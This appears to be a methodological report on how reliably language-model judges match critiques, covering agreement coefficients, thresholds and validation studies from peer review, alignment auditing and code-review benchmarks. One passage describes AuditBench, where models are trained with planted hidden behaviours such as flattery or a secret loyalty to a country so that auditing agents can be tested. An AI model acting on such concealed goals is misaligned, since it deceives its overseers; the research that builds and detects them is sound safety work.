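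Defenders of AC1 think that kappa and alpha overcorrect for chance. Feng and Zhao report Gwet's argument that the chance terms in kappa and alpha make sense only if all the ratings are independent, which is unrealistic when coders see the same material and recognise most of it. AC1's chance term instead combines the probability that two coders guessing between two labels will agree, which is 1/2, with an estimate of how often coders guess. That estimate is highest when the labels are evenly split and zero when every label is the same. Feng and Zhao also cite an experiment and a simulation in which AC1's chance term rose as the task got harder, while alpha's fell. One would expect a rise if coders guess more on hard tasks.

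Krippendorff objects that AC1 corrects for chance only when the two labels are equally common. Its chance term, $2q(1-q)$, is the *disagreement* that Scott's pi expects by chance, which equals the expected agreement only in that case. As one label becomes rare, AC1's correction shrinks and the coefficient approaches percent agreement, even though rare matches can still be hard to recognise.

For critique matching, the last row of the table seems to me a decisive reason not to rely on AC1. The program that never finds a match scores 0.91, slightly higher than coder B, who found six of coder A's eight matches. AC1 may be informative next to the full table of counts, but a high value alone is no evidence that a judge can match critiques.

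### How high should agreement be?

Krippendorff's thresholds are the best known in content analysis. As Artstein and Poesio report them, an alpha above .800 indicates good reliability, and values between .667 and .800 allow only tentative conclusions. Krippendorff was cautious about the .667 threshold from the start, and later described even .800 as "a pretty low standard". Artstein and Poesio also cite a textbook's conclusion that .90 would satisfy everyone and .80 would do in most situations.

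Deciding whether reliability meets a threshold should take into account the uncertainty in the estimate. In the newspaper example, Hayes and Krippendorff found an alpha of 0.76. They then used bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the coders' own judgments and computing alpha for each, and got a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.81. The chance that the true value was below 0.80 was about 95%, and the chance that it was below 0.70 was about 1%. The data were therefore reliable enough for a researcher who required 0.70, but not for one who required 0.80. Hayes and Krippendorff also reject the common practice of testing whether agreement is better than chance, because data can pass that test and still be far too unreliable to use.

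Many researchers instead use the labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. On their scale, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", and anything higher is "almost perfect". In medicine, researchers often accept values above 0.4. Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary, and the labels can make weak agreement seem adequate. A kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" on their scale but too low for even tentative conclusions on Krippendorff's. The 0.56 in the invented example is "moderate", although coder B's match rate is 50% higher than coder A's.

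Even an alpha of .800 may be too low when the aim is to report a percentage. Suppose a person finds 50 matches among 1,000 pairs, and a judge finds the same 50 plus 23 more. Alpha is .80, but the judge's match rate is 7.3% and the person's is 5.0%, a relative increase of almost half. If the 23 disagreements had been split about evenly between extra and missed matches, they would have largely cancelled out. Alpha does not show the direction of the disagreements, so researchers also need to report how many extra matches the judge finds and how many it misses.

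The acceptable amount of error depends on the use. An alpha between .667 and .800 might be enough to rank two critics whose recall differs by 30 percentage points, provided the judge's errors do not favour one of them. It would not be enough to show that overlap rose from 12% to 15%.

### What the coefficients leave out

An agreement coefficient can be trusted only as far as the labels used to compute it. Krippendorff requires coders to work independently, using only the same written instructions. Agreement becomes misleadingly high if the coders are close acquaintances, have a stake in the result, receive undocumented training, discuss the instructions or settle doubtful cases by consensus. Several of these problems can easily arise when researchers validate a matching judge. The researchers who wrote the prompt may also label the test pairs, or they may see the judge's verdict before labeling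 a pair themselves. Either would probably raise agreement without showing that other people would assign the same labels.

The instructions also have to be final before the test begins. Artstein and Poesio note that researchers in computational linguistics often break this rule by adding to the codebook as they go. Researchers testing a model break the same rule if they keep revising the prompt until the model's verdicts on the test pairs look right. Revising the prompt is reasonable during development, but the researchers then need new pairs for the test. They should also record the exact model version and settings, since someone with only the prompt may not be able to reproduce the verdicts.

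People and models should also get the same material and instructions. If the model reads the whole paper while people see only the two critiques, they may disagree because the people lack context. If people are asked only whether two critiques are similar while the model gets a page of rules, they are applying different criteria.

Hayes and Krippendorff ask for a random sample, or something close to one, of the material whose reliability is in question. This is awkward when matches are rare. According to ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of the text-analysis software, the sample should contain enough cases of each label to produce at least five agreements by chance. If a share $p$ of the pairs match, two coders who label $N$ pairs at random will agree on about $Np^2$ matches, so the rule requires

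$$N\geq\frac{5}{p^2}$$

This gives 500 pairs if 10% match, 2,000 if 5% match, and more than 5,000 at the roughly 3% that Kim and colleagues report for pairs from two human reviewers. Labelling that many pairs by hand is expensive, so researchers tend to oversample likely matches. That is sensible as long as they report how they chose the pairs and allow for it when they estimate error rates.

Artstein and Poesio advise that a sample should contain enough examples from every domain the coders will work on, because each domain has its own complications. A judge that does well on critiques of machine-learning papers may do worse on code review.

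Finally, coders can agree on every label they share and still divide the text differently. Krippendorff treats this as a separate reliability question and has developed versions of alpha that measure how much of the text two coders mark in common. For critique matching, two people would each mark the critiques in the same reviews before anyone compared pairs. The simplest version of alpha records only whether each stretch of text belongs to any critique, so it shows perfect agreement even if one coder marks a paragraph as one critique and the other marks it as two adjacent ones. Researchers therefore also need to compare the number of critiques and where each one begins and ends.

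### Could the model replace one annotator?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a standard for whether a model can take the place of one person in a group of annotators, whereas Krippendorff's thresholds concern whether the labels are good enough to use.

At least three people label the same items. The researchers set one person aside and check, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the rest of the group. Let $\rho_m$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and $\rho_h$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model wins against this person if a significance test supports

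$$\rho_m>\rho_h-\varepsilon$$

The researchers repeat this for each person, and the model passes if it wins against at least half of them. A model is cheaper and faster than a person, so researchers may accept one that is slightly worse. The allowance $\varepsilon$ sets how much worse it can be, so with $\varepsilon=0.1$ the model can fall up to 10 percentage points behind. A larger allowance is easier to justify when the human annotators are experts, whose time costs more, than when they are crowd workers.

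The researchers tried the test with six models on ten datasets and found that models could replace people in some cases but not others. This standard is useful when people disagree, because a model doesn't have to do better than a person to pass. But if experts often disagree about whether two critiques match, a model that is just as inconsistent can pass, and the resulting overlap figures will still be unreliable. A judge could also fail because the experts are exceptionally consistent, even though its labels would be good enough for the purpose.

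A further problem is that when matches are rare, a program can pass the test without finding any. Suppose each person calls 8% of pairs a match and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. A program that always answers "different" can do worse than a person only on the pairs that this person calls a match, so it can fall behind by at most 8 percentage points, less than the 10 that $\varepsilon$ allows. With enough pairs, it would pass. Researchers who use the test for critique matching should choose an $\varepsilon$ well below the match rate, or run the test on a set with many more matches.

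*AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a version that does not need the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares agreement in the mixed and all-human groups. The model passes if the mixed group's agreement is not meaningfully lower. If the researchers measure agreement with alpha, the program that always answers "different" should fail, because it would weaken agreement on the matches. Models passed in about half of the setups tested on real data, depending mainly on the task. About 100 items were often sufficient, but 100 random pairs of critiques from two human reviewers would contain only about three matches at the rate Kim and colleagues report.

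### A checklist for validation studies

These questions apply to any study that reports how well a judge matches critiques.

1. Did the researchers write down the matching rule before the test, and did the people and the judge receive the same rule and the same material?
2. Did at least two people label the pairs independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and how well did they agree?
3. How did the researchers choose the pairs, and how many of them truly match?
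4. Did anyone check whether different people, or different models, divide the reviews into the same critiques?
5. Do the verdicts hold up when the same model runs again and when a model from another developer judges the same pairs?
6. Does the study give the full two-by-two table, so that readers can see whether the judge adds more matches than it misses?
7. Is the lower end of the confidence interval for alpha above .800, or above .667 if the conclusions are only tentative?
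8. Would a program that always answers "different" have done about as well on the reported measure?

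## How well do judges match criticisms from different reviews of the same paper?

Most of the evidence on how well judges match critiques comes from peer review, where several people have usually reviewed the same paper. Four studies describe their checks in enough detail to assess them against the checklist. Two compare the judge with people, one compares it with other models, and one mainly compares a model with itself. None reports an alpha for matching, so the alphas below were calculated for this report from the published counts.

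### GPT-4 against human labels

Many later studies follow the design of *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had GPT-4 write feedback on 3,096 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and 1,709 ICLR papers, then measured how often it raised the same points as the official reviewers. GPT-4 also did the matching. It extracted a list of criticisms from each review, then read two lists and returned the matching pairs.

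On average, 30.85% of GPT-4's critiques of a *Nature*-family paper matched a critique by a given human reviewer, compared with 28.58% between two human reviewers. For ICLR papers, the averages were 39.23% for GPT-4 and a human reviewer and 35.25% for two human reviewers. The conclusion that GPT-4 overlaps with a reviewer about as much as another person does therefore depends on how the critiques were matched.

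In early trials, GPT-4 matched criticisms too leniently, so Liang and colleagues had it rate the similarity of each match from 5 to 10. They kept only matches rated 7 or higher, because those rated 5 ("somewhat related") or 6 ("moderately related") did not always agree with human judgment.

To test the result, they sampled 760 pairs of reviews and listed every possible pair of critiques, 12,035 in all. Three co-authors labelled these pairs without looking at GPT-4's judgments.

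| | GPT-4: match | GPT-4: different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: match** | 685 | 95 | 780 |
| **People: different** | 197 | 11,058 | 11,255 |
| **Total** | 882 | 11,153 | 12,035 |

GPT-4's sensitivity was 87.8% and its specificity 98.2%. Of the matches it reported, 77.7% were correct. The paper reports an F1 score of 82.4%, the harmonic mean of that precision and the sensitivity. Alpha is .81, just above Krippendorff's threshold of .800. A rough 95% interval has a lower bound of .79, and the true interval is probably wider because many of the pairs come from the same reviews.

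The best feature of this test is its sample, which includes every pair of criticisms from the chosen reviews. As a result, only 6.5% of the pairs match, which is close to the rate in actual use. The table also shows that GPT-4 overstated the match rate by 13%, reporting 882 matches where people found 780.

A weakness is that the table pools two kinds of comparison. Of the 760 pairs of reviews, 332 compare GPT-4 with a person and 428 compare two people. The main finding depends on the difference between these groups, but the pooled table would not show whether GPT-4 matched its own critiques more leniently than human ones. The labellers were also co-authors of the study, so they did not meet Krippendorff's requirement that coders be independent.

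Liang and colleagues also checked how accurately GPT-4 split reviews into separate critiques. Two co-authors compared 639 reviews with the lists GPT-4 had extracted from them and counted 2,634 correct critiques, 110 that GPT-4 had missed and 63 that it had extracted or split wrongly.

They also paired GPT-4's feedback on one paper with human reviews of a different paper. For the *Nature* family, the swapped reviews came from the same journal and broad field, and overlap fell from 30.85% to 0.43%. For ICLR, it fell from 39.23% to 3.91%. The swap was meant to test whether GPT-4's feedback was generic, but the result also suggests that the judge seldom matches critiques of unrelated papers. These critiques are easy to tell apart, though, because few of the pairs share a topic and vocabulary, as different critiques of the same paper often do.

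### Six newer judges on 164 pairs

Kim and colleagues tested much newer models on a much smaller set. Each judge received both critiques along with the paper's text, relevant images and any supplementary material, and sorted the pair into one of the four categories. They also tested two embedding models, which compare critiques as lists of numbers.

| Judge | Correct on match or no match | Correct on all four categories |
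|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.7% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.7% | 81.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.7% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.1% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.0% | 80.5% |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 80.5% | n/a |
| text-embedding-3-large | 77.4% | n/a |

Four of the judges got 152 of the 164 pairs right, and a fifth got 151. The 95% interval for the top four runs from 87.6% to 95.8%, so this set is too small to rank them. Kim and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 because it did best on the four categories, where it beat the next model by four pairs. The embedding models clearly did worse, even though the researchers had tuned those models' cut-offs on the same 164 pairs.

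The pairs came from a survey in which scientists rated all the critiques of a paper, then said whether each AI reviewer had noticed anything that the other reviewers had not. Some scientists listed particular critiques as unique, and Kim and colleagues drew 94 non-matching pairs from these. To get 70 matching pairs, they took AI critiques that nobody had listed as unique and searched by hand for a counterpart in another review.

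The set has 164 pairs of critiques, covering 32 papers. Both critiques are by AI in 85 pairs, and 79 pairs have one AI critique and one human critique. No pair has two human critiques. Among the non-matching pairs, 67 have different targets and 27 share a target but make different criticisms. Among the matching pairs, 48 make the same criticism with different evidence and 22 are near-paraphrases.

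This procedure probably leaves out many borderline pairs. A scientist who calls a critique unique has presumably seen nothing similar, and a researcher looking for a match will tend to pick a clear one. Kim and colleagues do not report how often a second person would label the pairs the same way. They describe the set as a tool for calibrating their judge, not as an independent benchmark.

### The same judge on rarer matches

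GPT-5.4 found 61 of the 70 true matches and missed 9. It correctly rejected 91 of the 94 other pairs and falsely matched 3. Together, the judge and the reference labels contain 134 "match" labels and 194 "different" labels, with 12 disagreements, so

$$\alpha=1-\frac{327\times12}{134\times194}=.85$$

This looks good, but 43% of these pairs match. At the 3.4% estimated for pairs from two human reviewers, the same error rates would make about half of the reported matches false, as noted earlier. On 1,000 such pairs, the judge would find about 30 of the 34 true matches and add about 31 false ones, so alpha is

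$$\alpha\approx1-\frac{1999\times35.2}{94.5\times1905.5}=.61$$

Accuracy would rise from 92.7% to 96.5%, because most pairs would be easy to reject. A program that always answered "different" would be 96.6% accurate.

The next table repeats the calculation for every kind of pair in the study. The match rates are the corrected estimates that Kim and colleagues published, and the last two columns are derived from their error rates.

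| Pairs | Share that truly match | Reported matches that are true | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled set | 43% | 95% | .85 |
| Two AI models | 20.9% | 88% | .84 |
| A human and an AI model | 5.1% | 59% | .69 |
| Two humans | 3.4% | 49% | .61 |

One of the study's main findings is that AI reviewers overlap with each other far more than human reviewers do. The judge is reliable enough when comparing AI reviewers, but its reliability is doubtful when comparing human ones. The finding still holds, because even before correction the judge matched 20.7% of pairs from two AI models and 6.0% of pairs from two people. The size of the gap is uncertain. It is about threefold in the raw figures and sixfold in the corrected ones.

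The .61 depends heavily on three false matches, and three errors in 94 pairs are compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 9%. The .61 also depends on the mix of pairs. In the labelled set, 29% of the non-matching pairs share a target, which makes them easy to mistake for matches, compared with only about 9% of non-matching pairs from two human reviewers, by the judge's count.

If all three false matches occurred on pairs with a shared target, the judge would falsely match only about 1% of the non-matching human pairs. About 85% of its reported matches would then be true, alpha would be about .85, and the true match rate for two human reviewers would be nearer 6% than 3.4%. But human critiques are often brief and leave context unstated, so the judge could also do worse on them than on AI critiques. We would learn more from labelling a few hundred pairs of human critiques and listing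 the errors by category than from testing a seventh model on the same 164 pairs.

### One auditor, run twice

Jin used a system based on Claude to match critiques, then had GPT-5.4 Pro audit 191 of the proposed matches, from nine papers that Jin had set aside before the auditing began. For each pair, GPT-5.4 Pro checked the type of match and whether the two critiques rated the problem as equally severe. It worked from 32 examples with correct answers. In one example, a complaint about too few test scenes does not match a complaint about too few competing methods, because adding scenes would not add methods.

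Two runs of the auditor agreed on 96.9% of the labels. Kappa was .918 for the overall verdict on each match and .946 for the type of match. Jin cites a kappa above .91 as evidence of validation across model families, but the detailed account of the audit shows that the figure comes from two runs of GPT-5.4 Pro, so it measures only how consistent that model is between runs.

The six disagreements between the runs all concerned whether a match was partial or merely related, which decides whether it counts towards recall.

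Jin also reports that the accuracy of the match labels on the held-out papers rose from 75.4% without verification to 88.5% with it. The 88.5% figure is better evidence of accuracy than the kappas are, and it is noticeably lower. A person settled the auditor's disagreements and reviewed a random sample of the cases where it agreed. But Jin does not report how often that person upheld the labels, or how often two people agreed on a match. The audit's only figure for human agreement is for quality ratings, where two annotators disagreed on 19 of 200 AI critiques that had matched nothing in the official reviews.

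In the earlier audit of 684 matches, 59% of the errors were scope inflation, or bundling. Bundling was most troublesome in critiques about the rigour of an evaluation, where 18 of 28 such matches had the wrong label. Jin then gave the verifier 13 more examples, including eight that contrasted correct and incorrect handling of bundles. In an internal test, this cut the scope errors from 21 to 6. So part of the problem comes from an unclear boundary in the instructions, which a better codebook can fix.

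The audit is less suited to finding missed matches because it started from pairs the system had already proposed. It can't provide the sensitivity and specificity that the other studies report.

### A majority of models as the standard

Gusev compared the grouping model, GPT-6 Luna, with Sol 6.1, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro. All four received the same lists of critiques and the same prompt, which Gusev had fixed before drawing the sample. The comparison covered 507 papers and 141,426 pairs of critiques from different reviews.

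At least two of the three models linked 1,464 of these pairs, or about 1%. Luna found 1,148 of those links, missed 316 and added 226 of its own. These counts give the precision of 83.6% and recall of 78.4% reported earlier, and an alpha of .81. GPT-4 had the same alpha in the study by Liang and colleagues, but that study compared it with human labels. Gusev notes that no public dataset has human labels showing which critiques in different reviews belong together, so the grouping step has not been checked against human judgment.

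The large sample let Gusev test whether the errors differ between the groups of papers being compared, which the other studies did not test. A detector had flagged some reviews as written or edited by a language model. Luna found 72.5% of the majority's links on papers with no flagged reviews and 84.2% on papers with several. For every 100 links the majority made, Luna made 87 in the first group and 101 in the second.

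This difference exaggerates how much more overlap there is on papers with flagged reviews. The gap between the two groups was 5.9 percentage points with Luna, but 3.9 to 5.1 points when Gusev used one of the other models or their majority vote. A single accuracy figure for the whole sample would not have shown the problem.

Gusev's main result avoids most of this problem because it compares pairs of reviews of the same paper. In the validation sample, two flagged reviews overlapped 7.4 points more than two unflagged ones when Luna did the grouping, and 7.0 to 7.3 points more with the alternatives. Luna's error rate also looked similar for flagged and unflagged pairs within a paper, although that check included only 70 majority links between unflagged reviews.

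Results for individual papers are much less dependable. When two models each split and grouped the reviews, their overlap figures for the same paper differed by 5.5 percentage points on average, which is large given that the average overlap was only 11% to 15%. An average over thousands of papers can still be informative if such errors mostly cancel out.

Gusev also ran a version of the swap test, grouping reviews of four different papers as if they were all of the same paper. Overlap was 0.2% for 2026 papers and 0.1% for 2027 papers. This suggests that Luna had not begun to merge unrelated critiques, but Gusev acknowledges that the test cannot rule out that Luna became more lenient when comparing critiques of the same paper.

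### Teachers' feedback and social-science evaluations

Evidence from education suggests that judges do much worse on pairs that experts find difficult. In *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026), English teachers read three sets of feedback on the same student essay and picked the set whose requested changes differed most from the others. Seven teachers made 458 such choices, and ten mathematics educators made 640 similar choices about comments on pupils' reasoning. Some of the feedback came from people and some from language models.

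The researchers then gave the task to models and measured how far each model's answers were from the experts'. They used the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when their distributions don't overlap. GPT-4.1 was closer to the experts than the alternatives were, but still far from them. On the essays, it scored 0.374, compared with 0.449 for a measure of shared wording and 0.493 for uniform guessing. On the mathematics comments, it scored 0.541, compared with 0.650 for guessing.

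GPT-4.1 agreed with the teachers' majority choice on 69.6% of the essay tasks they found easy and 25% of those they found hard. Guessing would give about 33%, but there were too few hard tasks to show that GPT-4.1 was worse than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored 25% on the hard tasks. If judges are also less accurate on hard cases when matching critiques, a test set made up mostly of clear cases, as Kim and colleagues' probably is, will overstate their accuracy.

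This may not carry over to critiques, because newer models may do better and each set of feedback averaged 143 words and could contain several separate comments. But GPT-4.1 agreed less with the experts when it had to score the similarity of two sets of feedback than when it could compare three (a distance of 0.452 instead of 0.374 on the essays). That result is directly relevant to matching, because a judge normally gets only two critiques at a time.

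Nam and colleagues also rewrote two of the mathematics comments in a more formal style while keeping their content. Similarity scores from five embedding models rose by between 17% and 82%, while scores from the two language-model judges changed by 5% or less. This is only weak evidence that style misleads language models less than embedding models, because the test used just two comments.

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions expert evaluations of social-science research, has compared human critiques with issues that GPT-5.2 Pro raised about the same papers. Its evaluation managers selected the human critiques they considered most important. According to the project's *Results* chapter, GPT-5.2 Pro also judged the quality of each match, scoring it as a percentage.

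A human critique counts as covered if its best match has a quality score of at least 30%. This cut-off is lenient, because a paper with ten human critiques would have 100% coverage even if the best match for each scored only 30%. The chapter also defines a weighted version of coverage that averages the match scores, which would give 30% in this example. The chapter defines precision in two conflicting ways, as the share of the model's issues that match a human concern and as the share that are substantive.

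According to the chapter, human validation of the matches is under way. The project's *Discussion* lists using a model as judge as a limitation and proposes that trained raters check the matches independently. Until they do, the coverage figures have no measured error rate.

### The studies against the checklist

The table leaves out the Unjournal project, which has no validation results yet, and the work on teachers' feedback, which tested a different task. The intervals for alpha are rough and probably too narrow, because they treat every pair as independent.

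| Question | Liang and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Jin | Gusev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did people and the judge follow the same rule? | Partly; only the judge used a rating scale | Partly; some labels came from a survey question | Comparison between two runs of a model | Comparison between models |
| How well did people agree on matches? | 89.8% on 800 pairs | Not reported | Not reported | No human labels |
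| Where did the pairs come from, and how many match? | All pairs from sampled reviews; 6.5% | Selected from survey answers; 43% | Matches the system proposed | All pairs from sampled papers; 1.0% |
| Did anyone check the splitting? | Yes | Researchers split human reviews by hand | Yes | Yes |
| Did the test include a second run or other models? | GPT-4 only | Six models from three developers | Second run of the auditor | Three other models |
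| Are there full counts of both kinds of error? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, against other models |
| What is alpha? | .81 (.79 to .83) | .85 (.77 to .93); about .61 for human pairs | Not available for accuracy | .81 (.79 to .82), against other models |
| How accurate are the judge and a program that always answers "different"? | 97.6% and 93.5% | 92.7% and 57.3%; for human pairs, 96.5% and 96.6% | Not available | 99.6% and 99.0% |

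No interval lies entirely above .800, so by Krippendorff's standard the two comparisons with people support tentative conclusions at most. The results for pairs of human critiques in Kim and colleagues' data may not support even tentative conclusions.

### How well do people agree with each other?

The most informative figure comes from Liang and colleagues, who collected three human labels for each of 800 pairs of criticisms. GPT-4 had labeled half of the pairs as matches and half as different. On average, two people agreed on 89.8% of the pairs. Each person's labels had an F1 score of 88.7% against the majority, but this score is inflated because the majority included that person's own label.

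Matches are far more common in the sample than in ordinary reviews. Based on the larger set of 12,035 pairs, people would label about 39% of the pairs in such a sample as matches, which puts alpha at about .79.

How well people agreed with each other on ordinary pairs depends on whether their disagreements were about pairs that GPT-4 had accepted or rejected. In the larger set, people judged fewer than 1% of the pairs that GPT-4 had rejected to be matches. If they labelled the 800 pairs in the same way, they disagreed on at most about 2% of the rejected pairs, so most of their disagreements must have been about accepted ones. Weighting the accepted and rejected halves by how common such pairs are in real reviews gives an alpha between about .76 and .88 for agreement between people. GPT-4's agreement with people, .81, is within that range, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed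 with each other.

Two other studies provide partial evidence. Nam and colleagues' essay results show that the teachers often disagreed. If the teachers had all given the same answer on every task, uniform guessing would have had an average distance of 0.65 from their answers, but the actual average was 0.493. The teachers must therefore have split on at least about a quarter of the tasks, and probably on many more.

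In *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (2026), two computer science graduate students with reviewing experience read each paper and judged whether a passage from a generated review had the same intent as a reference passage. They did not know that a model had written one of the two. The paper reports percent agreement and AC1, and treats an AC1 above 0.5 as moderate to good agreement. People could score above 0.5 without agreeing on which passages match, as the program that always answers "different" shows.

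None of these studies measures human agreement under a rule as strict as Gusev's. Agreement may well be lower under such a rule, as it was for the finest categories in the usability test described earlier.

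## How well do judges recognise a known defect in a critique?

When researchers plant a bug in a program, or learn from a later fix what was wrong with it, the judge only has to decide whether a critique describes that defect. This is a narrower question than whether two reviews of a paper raise the same issue, since both reviewers may be right and neither review can serve as an answer key for the other. The judge also makes fewer comparisons, because a benchmark with one known bug per program needs only one for each comment.

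The published studies do not clearly show that judges agree with people more often on this task than on pairs of reviews, although one would expect this. One reason is that most of the studies tested the judge on very few cases.

### Critics and auditors built for oversight

In early research on critics for AI oversight, people decided whether a critique had found the defect. Saunders and colleagues included deliberately misleading summaries in their experiments, and human labellers judged the results. For the CriticGPT study of 2024, contractors inserted bugs into model-written code and described each bug, and contractors also rated whether a critique had caught it. The models in these studies are long out of date. Researchers still use planted defects, but a model now usually does the grading.

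One successor is the automated alignment audit, which tests a model for hidden or unwanted tendencies. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that alignment audits take a lot of researchers' time. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to compare tools for automating these audits. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An investigator agent questions a model and then writes ten predictions about its hidden behaviour. A language model decides whether any of the ten describes the planted behaviour.

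Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, which required more than 11,000 verdicts. Success rates ranged from 22.3% with one of the weakest tools to 58.0% with the best. In describing their method, they don't say how often people would agree with the verdicts.

Some of those verdicts are probably difficult. The planted behaviours include both flattery and excessive deference to users, and a prediction that the model "tells people what they want to hear" is close enough to each that a lenient judge would accept it for both. The ranking of the tools might still be right if the judge were equally lenient with all of them, but a tool that led the agent to make vaguer predictions would gain an unfair advantage. Researchers could measure such false matches by showing the judge predictions about one model with the planted behaviour of another.

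Even when the defect is known, someone has to decide how precisely a critique must describe it. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents an automated auditor that looks for mistakes in benchmarks for AI agents. A judge compares each finding with an issue that human experts had corrected, and labels it aligned, partial or unrelated. A finding is partial if it identifies the right area but not the exact problem. The instructions are lenient. If the judge is unsure between partial and unrelated, it must choose partial, and if it is unsure between aligned and partial, it must choose aligned when the root cause is the same. Gusev's instruction to keep doubtful critiques apart makes matches less likely.

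The same prompt treats two descriptions as the same problem if fixing one would fix "or make irrelevant" the other. This rule could give credit to very general findings. Suppose the known defect is that a grading script rejects correct answers that end in a space, and the auditor recommends deleting the whole task. Deleting the task would make the defect irrelevant, so the auditor could get credit without having noticed it.

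### Code review benchmarks

Most code review benchmarks with a model judge report no comparison with people, so Khan and colleagues recommend that benchmarks compare the judge with experts on a separate set of examples, and that the field accept no benchmark without one. Their survey of 104 papers from 2015 to 2025, 44 of them from the period of large language models, also found problems with human evaluation: many studies did not report how many people took part, how experienced they were, what rules they followed or how well they agreed.

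Four benchmarks report a comparison with people, so they are probably better than average in this respect. Their definitions of a known defect differ.

The references in **SWR-Bench** (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Code Review*) are reviewers' suggestions that led developers to change the code. Only 31.8% of these suggestions concern how the program behaves. The rest concern documentation, structure and other maintenance matters, which means many of the references propose improvements rather than bug fixes.

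Zeng and colleagues randomly selected 100 AI-written reviews. Three experts and two Gemini models, working independently from the same instructions, judged whether each review had raised each reference. Any two of the five agreed on between 89.2% and 94.9% of these labels, which is the basis for the paper's claim of about 90% agreement with people.

The paper gives no kappa, and high agreement was easier to reach because the systems tested missed most of the references, with recall ranging from 8% to 28%. If a fifth of the references in the sample were found, a program that always answered "missed" would be right 80% of the time, and the reported agreement would correspond to a kappa between about 0.66 and 0.84. The number of decisions is also fairly small. Half of the benchmark's pull requests have no references and the others have 1.9 on average, so 100 reviews would contain between 95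 and 190 decisions.

The same test suggests that recognising an issue is easier than describing it. Two human evaluators agreed on the type of change, such as documentation or program logic, only 67.4% to 83.6% of the time. Agreement on severity was lower, even though scores one point apart on a ten-point scale counted as agreement.

*SWE-PRBench* uses comments that human reviewers made on real pull requests as its references. Its judge labels each AI comment as confirmed (it raises the same issue as a human comment), plausible or fabricated. The often-quoted kappa of 0.75 comes from 30 comments, ten from each class, which someone relabelled using the published rules without seeing the judge's verdicts. The description of this test does not say who relabelled them or whether more than one person did.

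The two sets of labels agreed on 25 of the 30 comments. With a sample this small, the 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0.50 to 0.89. Recall depends mainly on the confirmed comments, and the test included only ten. Even if all ten were correct, as many as a quarter of the judge's confirmed matches could be wrong.

The benchmark also compares two judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a larger sample of 127 comments, all by one critic on ten pull requests. The judges gave the same label to 78.7% of the comments, with a kappa of 0.616. Neither test covers the last scoring step, in which an embedding model enforces one-to-one matching and can remove the credit for a correct verdict.

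Zheng and colleagues tested two ways of using a judge in MCR-Bench, their benchmark of multi-round reviews. The judge either decides whether a comment identifies a particular known defect or gives the comment a general score for qualities such as usefulness and clarity. Four developers, each with more than five years' experience, labelled which defects the comments had found.

| Judge | Agreement when checking for the defect | Agreement when scoring quality |
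|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.67 | 0.55 |

The figures are quadratic weighted kappas, which penalise large differences between two scores more than small ones, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.75 from *SWE-PRBench*. Two older measures based on shared wording reached only 0.21 and 0.27.

All three models agreed more closely with the developers when they checked for the defect than when they scored quality. But the developers had labelled defects, not quality, so models scoring quality were answering a different question. The result shows that a quality score is a poor substitute for matching, but not that quality is harder to judge.

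Zheng and colleagues say that the developers labelled 10% of the comments, but give neither the number of comments nor how often the developers agreed with each other. They report a kappa of 0.87 between two human annotators, but those annotators were checking the list of known defects before any critic had seen the code. Hits were probably common in the sample, since the models found between 34% and 63% of the defects in the main experiment, so the high figures are unlikely to result from a sample made up mostly of easy misses.

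### One known bug, three developers

*CR-Bench-v2* comes closest to the ideal of a single verified defect. It starts from bugs that developers of open-source Python projects fixed. For each bug, a program traces the faulty lines back to the pull request that introduced them, and the critic reviews that pull request. The benchmark keeps only bugs that trace to exactly one pull request. Claude Opus 4.5 then describes each bug in under 100 words, using the original problem report and the fix. The main experiments use 174 such bugs.

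The judge receives this description, the names of the files changed in the fix, and one comment by the critic. It labels the comment as a hit, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise. To test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this role, two software engineers and a technical director at the company that built the benchmark independently labelled 60 comments by one critic.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same label as at least two of the three people on 43 of 60 comments (71.7%), and it agreed with all three on 17 (28.3%). Pairs of people agreed with each other on 48% to 75% of comments. None of these percentages is corrected for chance agreement.

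The published figures imply that all three developers agreed on 29 comments and split two to one on the other 31, with the same developer in the majority every time. The majority label was always theirs, so the 71.7% measures the judge's agreement with that one developer. The judge's agreement with the other two averaged 50%.

| Comparison | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 66% |
| The judge and one person | 57% |

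The three developers were not very reliable themselves. With three labels, coders who guess will agree at least a third of the time, so the developers' alpha cannot have been higher than about .49, well below Krippendorff's minimum of .667. The judge passes the alternative annotator test if it is allowed to be 30 percentage points worse than a person, but fails if it is allowed to be only 20 points worse.

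Some of the disagreement is about whether a comment that misses the known bug is a valid suggestion or noise. Deciding that requires understanding the code. The published example annotation includes the fix and a link to the pull request, but the judge's prompt contains neither, so the human annotators may have had more information than the judge.

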